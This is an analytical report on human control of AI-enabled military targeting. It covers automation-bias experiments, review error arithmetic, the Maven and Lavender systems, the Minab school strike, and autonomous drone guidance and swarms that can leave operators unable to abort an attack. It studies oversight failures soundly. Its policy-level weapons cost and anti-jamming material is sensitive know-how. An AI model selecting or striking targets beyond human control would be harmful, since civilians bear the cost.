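The participants had no way to check, because the mark had disappeared and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. Their initial confidence averaged only about 55 percent. It is reasonable for an unsure person to defer to a partner they believe is better at the task. The participants' mistake was to believe this of a robot that was guessing, which the experiment gave them little chance to discover. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, but it is relevant to a reviewer who sees the evidence only briefly and never learns how earlier strikes turned out.

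### Cadets and soldiers

Recent experiments with military participants have found less deference. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

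The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the cadets' better performance in practice rounds. It may reflect military training, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), while the description made little difference to the public. Considering how well an adviser was tested is sensible if the tests resembled real use.

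Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of all trials, which they call algorithm aversion. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so this figure would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes trials in which a person's first answer already agreed with the advice, so there was nothing to change.

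In a video experiment, neither right nor wrong advice made a statistically significant difference to whether 81 trainee officers in Australia shot the right people. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed them clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The advice appeared on some clips as labels like those of image-recognition software. The trainees knew the labels could be wrong and could look at the object for themselves. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

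*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has the largest of these military samples. The researchers tested a rebuilt version of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

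The result is hard to reconcile with disputed press reports that Israeli reviewers in Gaza spent as little as 20 seconds on a proposal, but reviewers can be quick because they were ordered to be, rather than because they trust the software. More importantly, preferring a human source is different from catching a machine's errors, since someone could approve fewer of the software's proposals and still fail to identify the wrong ones. If more detail makes people approve more strikes, it helps only where the extra approvals are correct.

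How much people deferred to the machine in these experiments seems to depend heavily on what they could see. They deferred most when the evidence had disappeared or they were busy with something else, and least when the object was in plain view.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Experiments seem to understate how often people miss a machine's mistakes. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for attention to fade or for trust to build as it can over months of good results. Horowitz and Kahn's advisers were wrong about half the time, and an army would not knowingly field software that poor. Experimenters also often warn participants that the machine can be wrong, whereas a crew may hear more about its successes.

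In other ways, the experiments could understate how well real operators catch mistakes. Real operators have more training than students and can often ask a colleague or call another unit. They also know that people will die if they are wrong, and fear may make them check harder but also fire sooner. None of these experiments included an enemy who had studied the software and was trying to fool it. Their error rates therefore can't be applied directly to a missile battery or a targeting office.

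### How many errors a review removes

If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors would miss 20. A second reviewer who catches 80 percent of the remaining errors would miss 4. On these figures, human review looks like a very good safeguard.

Suppose that a system makes 100 errors, and half of them lie in data that the reviewer also relies on. For example, an outdated record might list a house as a weapons store. The software uses that record, and when the reviewer looks up the house, the same record appears to confirm the proposal. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the other 50 errors but none of those in the shared data, 10 of the first group and all 50 of the second get through, for a total of 60.

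| Review | Visible errors left | Hidden errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| A second reviewer with the same data | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| A second reviewer with a separate source | 2 | 10 | 12 |

If *n* reviewers share the same data, 50 + 50 × 0.2ⁿ errors remain, so adding reviewers never brings the number below 50. The last row assumes that the second reviewer has an independent source, such as a recent photograph or a person who knows the street, and can use it to catch 80 percent of each kind of error.

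Even the reduction from 60 to 52 is probably an overestimate. It assumes that the second reviewer catches the errors the first one missed as often as any other errors, but those are likely to be harder to catch. Each reviewer may also rely on the other. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second person made no significant difference to how many events the crews missed or how many false instructions they obeyed.

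The 80 percent catch rate is also generous. Students in the first cockpit experiment resisted only about 35 percent of false instructions. A reviewer who did no better would catch about 17 of the 50 visible errors, leaving about 83 of the total 100.

This calculation also covers only what reaches the reviewer. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives the machine's choice too much weight, from a process that narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. If software wrongly discards the evidence that a building is a school, nothing on the screen would prompt the commander to question the target.

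### When people do catch errors

On September 26, 1983, computers at the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. By his later account, he doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the glow of rocket engines.

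Petrov's decision shows that a person can overrule a machine under extreme pressure, but we can't estimate from one case how often people do so. The case is also well known because he was right, and since no real attack occurred, we don't know whether the same scepticism would have led an officer to dismiss a true warning. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. A different report from him might not have led to war, since others would still have had to order a launch.

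He had some important advantages over a reviewer working through a list of targets. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he had reasons for doubt that did not come from its computers. The American officers who correctly dismissed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 also had separate evidence.

Training can help with ordinary errors. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka's team told some of the students about automation bias and explained both kinds of error. These students obeyed an average of 2.59 of 6 false instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with normal training. Telling students only that they must verify every instruction did not significantly improve their performance, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no instruction.

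The way a display presents the evidence may matter more. Skitka's team gave 70 other students a written scenario in which the computer reported that one engine was on fire and the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The text stated how reliable each source was and gave both equal prominence. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. This suggests that people in the simulated cockpit obeyed false instructions because they failed to look at the gauges, not because they looked and still believed the computer. The written scenario had no time pressure, though, so a better display might not work as well in a real cockpit.

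Holbrook and colleagues point to another approach, making people think before they see the machine's answer or showing the answer only on request. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust with such methods, but their task was planning healthy meals. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

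### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the operators of automated systems for failures that the operators had little control over. She compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She writes that the operators absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

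One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, and they received much of the blame. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot abruptly disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

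One reply is that automation can also let operators escape responsibility too easily. Dobos and colleagues describe the fear of a "responsibility gap", in which soldiers take less care because they can blame the machine, and "moral buffering", in which people defer to the machine to avoid guilt. These worries are compatible with Elish's claim, because a reviewer might feel little responsibility when approving a strike and still take all the blame at the inquiry.

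The evidence is mixed on whether holding operators responsible makes them check more carefully. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But when the researchers made pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, in which case the threat of punishment would not make others more careful.

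Military inquiries blame operators less consistently than Elish would predict. The Vincennes inquiry recommended no discipline for the captain, and Army researchers warned against blaming the Patriot crews too much. Her argument is strongest where the operator lacked the information, time, authority or means to prevent the failure. The Gettysburg is a harder case for her argument, because investigators thought its captain had enough information to hold fire.

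## What does human approval amount to when software proposes the targets?

Unlike an air-defence crew, which judges an object that its own radar is following, a targeting office usually judges a file containing a location, a description of what is there, images and a reason to attack it. The staff may never see the place, and parts of the file may be years old. They often have more time than an air-defence crew, but they may have hundreds of other files to review. Decision-support software now gathers much of the material in these files and sometimes suggests the target.

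### From data to an approved strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a warehouse. Software compares the picture with earlier ones and finds more trucks than usual. Another program finds that the phones of two known enemy officers have been nearby, and a records search finds a five-year-old report that describes the building as a weapons store. The decision-support system links these items because they share a location, gives the warehouse a high score and puts it near the top of a list of proposed targets.

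People can then check the proposal at several points. An intelligence analyst confirms that the building is what the file describes. Other staff check the building against the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. A lawyer considers whether the attack would be legal, a specialist estimates how many civilians it might kill, and a commander approves or refuses the attack. Shortly before the strike, somebody should look at the site again in case it has changed.

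Most of these people accept the description of the building without checking it. If a furniture company bought the warehouse three years ago, the lawyer may give advice that is correct for a weapons depot, and the commander may approve an attack that would have been lawful if the building still held weapons. Perhaps only two of the six people who handled the file had a real chance to catch the mistake.

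*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe how the US military handles targets it selects in advance. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of these targets that has grown over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers look at each target again. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images more closely.

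That order seems backwards. Software can easily compare images of every target on the list, while a hurried reviewer may miss the anomaly that would have prompted the comparison.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's main targeting program is the Maven Smart System, from the US software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. The system now combines satellite images, radar data and reports from human sources. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which Albergotti says reduces hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets and help rank them, choose munitions and calculate fuel. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

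Maven's users include intelligence analysts, planners and commanders in many headquarters. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, said in 2025 that it had more than 20,000 users. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using Maven had matched the output of the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000.

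Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Computer vision has improved since then, so the current system probably does better. These scores measure how well the software labels what is in a picture, not how often a headquarters approves a wrong target.

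US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, although the government had fallen out with Anthropic over the model's use. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

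It is not clear what "suggested" means here. Albergotti's sources said that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites come from the existing list. Both accounts could be right if the software mainly retrieved and ranked old entries. In that case, it did not originally choose the sites, but it may have influenced which of them the military attacked on the first day. Any mistake already in an entry would have stayed there.

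### How much time does each target get?

At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a headquarters has to clear one every 86 seconds. The time each reviewer has per target depends on how many reviewers share the work. Nobody has published that number for the Iran campaign, so the staffing levels below are assumptions. The table also assumes that reviewers never pause and do all the checking on the day of the strikes.

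| Reviewers on duty at any moment (assumed) | Time per target, one reviewer each | Time each, if two check every target separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 200 | 4 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Careful review is possible even when the number of targets is high, at least for fixed targets. If two people each spent half an hour on every target, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 1,000 hours of work. That would require 125 people in three eight-hour shifts, with about 42 on duty at a time. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find 125 analysts. It can also check fixed targets in the weeks before a war.

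However, adding analysts does not give the commander more time. A commander who approved all 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have 43 seconds for each. In practice, commanders delegate the decision or approve targets in batches, and someone who approves a batch of 100 is mostly approving the process that produced it.

Rejections also use up time. If headquarters expects 1,000 strikes and reviewers reject one proposal in three, they have to examine 1,500 proposals, with a third less time for each. This gives reviewers who are behind schedule a reason to stop rejecting proposals.

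Some people have worked at close to the fastest rates in the table. Bloomberg's 2024 report described a Maven operator who could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without the system. At 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 12.5 hours. A trained person can probably tell in 45 seconds whether a picture shows a rocket launcher, but not whether a building has changed hands since the last report.

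### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham of a program called Lavender. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these officers, Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the early weeks it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, and the main check was whether the target was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent were correct. The officers said the army then let staff adopt the program's lists without examining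 why each person was listed.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on the list. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors unless many of the mislabelled people were women.

Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 working days for one person. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, which 200 people could finish in about 12 working days. Establishing whether a particular man is a fighter may take much longer than half an hour, but the army could have chosen a review longer than 20 seconds and shorter than a full investigation.

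A separate system, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. The Israeli military described it publicly in 2023 and said that it aimed for the system's recommendations to match a person's identifications completely. Complete agreement is a doubtful goal because it could mean either that both were always right or that the reviewer accepted every recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel's new targeting process produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas Israel had previously produced 50 a year there.

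The Israeli military denied the main claims about Lavender. It told the Guardian that it had no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called the program a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

This disagreement may be partly about words, because a database that combines evidence about people can also rank them. The accounts conflict more directly over what analysts did. Six officers told similar stories, which is fairly good evidence of how some units worked, especially because they were describing their own conduct, but outsiders can't check it without the army's records. The written rules may also have required an independent examination that busy units skipped.

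### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest account of the day. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of it until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than ten years ago. Teachers had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were phoning parents to collect their children. Munitions then struck at least five buildings in the compound.

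Anyone could have learned from public sources that the building was a school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, and Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included the school. Just Security explains that the neighbouring buildings, which the Guard's navy used, were a lawful military target. The main factual question is therefore how the school building was given the same label.

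The evidence of US responsibility is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that the military's own investigation had preliminarily found the US responsible. But President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," and the administration has not formally accepted that finding.

What went wrong inside the targeting process is known mainly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts fit together fairly well:

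- An analyst identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but the finding did not reach the staff who developed targets, an official told the Associated Press. Kaine (2026), a US senator's letter to the defense secretary, says that the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.
- The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on CNN's reporting.
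- Senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Two sources said so to CNN, as reported by Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

Wes Bryant, a former official of the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, said that staff cuts had ended the office's work on updating the no-strike list, which people in the Pentagon already knew was out of date.

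Repeated revalidation didn't help, probably because each reviewer consulted the same old record. The alerts were more useful because, although they didn't show that the building was a school, they showed that the file needed a new look before anyone relied on it. If CNN's sources are right, the software had given the commanders enough information to pause.

Checking the flagged targets again might not have taken long. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 targets carried such alerts and that an analyst with a recent image needed half an hour to check each one. Forty analysts could have checked all 300 in under four hours. These figures are invented, and getting recent images could take longer than studying them, but the United States chose the day the war began and could have allowed time for both.

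### Did AI contribute?

Officials and reporters disagree about this. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years, and he argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can search far more information than human staff. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan, both from before the military had language models to help with targeting. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed 10 civilians in 2021.

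On October 15, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished US inquiry blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). This should count for more than what sources said in March, because the investigators had interviewed those involved. But "overreliance on AI" could describe several failures. Maven may have moved the compound up the list, or a language model may have summarised the old record without mentioning its age. Staff may also have skipped their own checks because they assumed the software had done them. In the first case, the same strike might still have happened without AI, a few days later. The last case is automation bias, and working without the software might have prevented the strike.

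The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI tools sift data and humans always make the final decision on targets. His statement could be true under any of these explanations. The public still doesn't know who approved the strike, what that person's screen showed, or whether anyone did the last check in the final 48 hours.

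### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm, spent months matching names to open sources. The Minab prosecutor later gave a "final count".

| Source of the count | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, in Crust News | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, in Associated Press | 157 to 168 | 123 identified by name |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 | Most of them |
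| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The last row may come from mistaking 168 deaths for 168 children. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two US strikes that day, 22 of them apparently in the city of Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, which matches the prosecutor's figure. Some early reports gave 175 or more, which now looks too high.

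The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The State Department said it did not find the mission's report credible. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that even an unintended attack on the school was not a "blameless mistake", because the military has to take all feasible precautions. That seems right on the reported facts, since rechecking an old file is a very feasible precaution.

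The US inquiry does not appear to have been published by early December. Its author submitted a first version to Central Command in April. In June, senators drafted a bill to withhold much of the defense secretary's travel money until lawmakers received it and other overdue reports, according to WOKV's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections. After a US missile killed the 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

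The delay also affects later strikes. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. They also said that the usual in-depth intelligence review had not begun by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

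### Does the software improve review or hollow it out?

Supporters of decision-support systems can cite Minab as evidence. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, investigators found that an analyst's note went unread and that the military's systems did not exchange data. A program that compared every target with recent images, maps and business listings might well have flagged the school, and fatigue would not have made its checks less reliable after the first few hundred entries. If software also collects the documents and drafts the paperwork, staff have more time to examine the evidence.

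Critics reply that headquarters will use the saved time to attack more targets. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that people risk relying too much on the machine's output and "short-circuiting critical human review". The witnesses at the September 2026 hearing in Washington, which Oliverio covered, had a similar worry.

Both sides can be right, because the number of wrong strikes depends on both the error rate and the number of strikes. Suppose a staff working by hand approves 50 targets a day and 2 percent are wrong, which makes one wrong strike a day. If software halves the error rate to 1 percent but the same staff approves 1,000 targets a day, there are ten wrong strikes a day. To keep the number at one, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the original rate.

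A defender of fast targeting could argue that 1,000 strikes in a day may end a war sooner, or destroy missiles before the enemy can launch them. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Second World War and in Vietnam it could take up to six months to get from collecting intelligence to bombing, and a delay that long also leads to attacks on places that have changed. Speed can therefore make the evidence fresher, but it did not at Minab, where the description of the building was at least ten years out of date.

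Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the US military had revised its targeting doctrine. According to the Minab accounts, a warning that a file was out of date did not stop the approval in February. This suggests judging any such revision by whether a warning like that stops the approval until somebody has looked again.

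## Do speed and cost pressures weaken human control?

If the accounts of the Minab strike are right, commanders skipped a recheck to meet a deadline their own side had set. Often the enemy imposes the deadline, because a missile is about to hit or a jammer is about to cut the link to a drone. Armies also run short of pilots, and procurement officials want weapons sooner and for less money. These pressures weaken different parts of human control, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

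### Reaction time

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further than a straight line would. Allowing for this, the horizon of an object *h* metres above the sea is about 4.12 × √*h* kilometres away. The radar can first detect the missile when their two horizons meet. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile flying at 5 metres, that distance is:

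4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 27.6 km

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this in 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 31. The operator gets only part of that time. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the software needs 10 seconds to form and label a track, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to fly out:

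| Seconds available | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 | 31 |
| From the horizon to the 5 km line | 75 | 25 |
| After the software has labelled the track | 65 | 15 |
| After allowing for the interceptor's flight | 55 | 5 |

A captain can ask a question and get an answer in 55 seconds, but 5 seconds is barely enough time to read the label. When a missile is fast enough to leave only 5 seconds, a person has to make the real decision earlier, by choosing when to switch on an automatic mode and which directions it covers.

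A navy can pay to put its radar higher, which lets it detect missiles farther over the curve of the Earth. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres adds about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile. A radar aircraft at 8,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile 378 kilometres away, which gives 21 minutes of warning, or 7 minutes against the faster missile. The shortage of time therefore depends partly on what navies buy and whether it works. The Gettysburg had a radar aircraft overhead on the night it shot down a friendly jet, but the aircraft's radar was having problems.

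Attacks are also getting faster and larger. Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones at Ukraine in November 2026, about 44 percent of them jet-powered, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). The largest attack involved 707 drones. If they had arrived evenly over ten hours, Ukraine's defenders would have faced a new one every 51 seconds. Drones usually arrive in bunches, which makes many of the gaps shorter.

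Short reaction time explains only some of the known accidents. It better explains the Patriot accident, in which the crew had about a minute to judge a British Tornado, than the Vincennes accident, in which the captain had more than three and a half minutes.

In a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Kasapoglu argues more broadly that the advantage in "hyperwar" goes to the side that can process information, command its forces and strike faster. He may well be right, but gaining an advantage by acting faster is different from having to act before a missile on the horizon arrives. A headquarters usually loses little by taking an extra half hour to check a warehouse before a strike. Golden Dome's planned shift to more automation in a large attack has a stronger justification because the missiles would already be on their way.

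### Jamming

A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot steers it by watching the camera's video, and both the video and the steering commands usually travel by radio. A jammer near the target can drown out these signals just as the drone gets close, and a hill can also block them. In 2023, jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems weighing several tons to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, according to the French research institute Ifri (2026).

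One answer is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes TFL-1, a guidance module with a camera and a small computer. According to DroneXL (2026), the operator marks a target from up to 1,000 metres away, and the drone locks on and completes the strike, even if it loses all contact with the operator.

There is still a human in the loop because the operator chose the target, but the operator may lose the ability to call off the attack. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that one drone with the module flies at up to 80 kilometres per hour and needs no link for the last 500 to 1,000 metres. At full speed, that stretch takes 23 to 45 seconds. If a civilian walks up to the vehicle in that time and the link is down, nobody can stop the drone. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, so the loss of control is fairly modest compared with older weapons.

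The financial case for the module is very strong. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts its price at $100, and other reports put such modules at around $50. A complete drone costs $480, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. A CSIS report quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

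Suppose a plain drone costs $430 and hits 15 percent of the time, while one with a $50 module hits 75 percent of the time. Each hit then costs about $2,870 without the module and $640 with it. Even if the actual hit rate with the module were only 30 percent, each hit would cost $1,600, so an army would need a strong reason not to use it.

The hit rates are less certain than the prices. Defence Matters reports that the TFL-1's developers claim two to four times as many hits, but that nobody has published independent test data. RBC-Ukraine, drawing on *Le Monde*, says that all of the first ten test launches hit. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten hits in ten launches show with 95 percent confidence only that the true hit rate is above about 74 percent in conditions like those of the trials.

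A hit rate also doesn't measure how often a drone attacks the wrong thing, which could be a house. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris.

### The cable that keeps a pilot in control

An army can keep control of its drones despite jamming. A drone can trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, and radio jammers cannot affect this link. The pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had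 been "far more effective" than AI-based targeting.

Fibre-optic control has remained important as the software has improved. By April 2026, Ukraine had delivered 92 percent as many fibre-optic drones that year as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). But the cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. Ifri says Russian fibre-optic drones usually have a range of 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 65.

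Beyond that range, the pressure for autonomy is much stronger. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in about three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine's defence ministry says that operators fly its AI-equipped long-range drones to a chosen map square, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

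A satellite link can in principle keep a distant operator connected, but another party may control the link. In November, SpaceX's military satellite service, Starshield, restricted the speed at which Ukrainian users could operate. According to Kryzhanivska's November *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026), every mission that used the service had reportedly failed after three days. A drone that needs no link also avoids this problem.

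It is hard to tell how often software now picks the target. In 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that systems in Ukraine typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. By December 2026, some Russian designs could do all of this without an operator, and Russia had just struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones (Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Autonomous guidance doesn't establish that the drones chose their own targets, because some may only have flown to coordinates that a person had entered.

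Some designs fall in between. In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported on a Swedish drone that chose its target within an area a person had mapped. Whether that person controlled the attack depends heavily on how big the area was and who else was in it.

The Hornet strikes are a small part of the drone war. Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026) quotes Ukraine's defence minister as saying that the country's drone units had struck more than 800,000 verified targets since the start of the year. He was speaking around June, which implies roughly 400,000 every three months. Even if all 10,000 Hornets had hit something, they would account for about 2.5 percent of that three-month figure. Other drones also use AI guidance, so the total AI-guided share is higher, but nobody appears to have published it.

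### One operator for many drones

Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, according to the same November brief by Kryzhanivska. If all were single-use attack drones and each pilot flew five a day, about 5,000 pilots could use them up in a year. A shortage of pilots therefore limits how many drones can arrive together more than it limits the total used in a year. This matters because drones that arrive together can overwhelm a defence.

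Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, sells software that lets a group of drones divide the work among themselves. Its founder told Defense One (2025) that the software had cut the number of people needed for a mission from nine to three: a navigator, a planner and a drone operator. In a typical mission, one drone observes a trench and two attack it. The drones decide which goes first and when, but *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the operator orders the strike and can abort it.

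| Drones in one group | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| 3 | Usual number in combat with Swarmer's software |
| 8 | Largest number reported in combat with it |
| Up to 10 | Claimed for a Russian system with a single operator |
| 25 | Swarmer's tests |
| More than 100 | Tests that Swarmer has announced |
| 690 | The number Swarmer designed its software to handle |

The Swarmer numbers come from Ukraine's Arms Monitor and *Drone Swarms Go to War*, and the Russian claim comes from a 2026 issue of Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Western companies are working on the same idea. In Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports on flight trials of a French system with a single operator, and *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports on an Israeli demonstration.

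*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls these groups of drones a battlefield staple in Ukraine, while RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that swarms have not appeared there on any meaningful scale. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a swarm. RUSI, a British think tank, uses the term only for drones with collective intelligence that react to new situations by themselves. A Ukrainian colonel who told Janes that swarming software was "not combat proven yet" was similarly referring to attacks without an operator. Three drones carrying out an order to attack one trench don't meet either definition.

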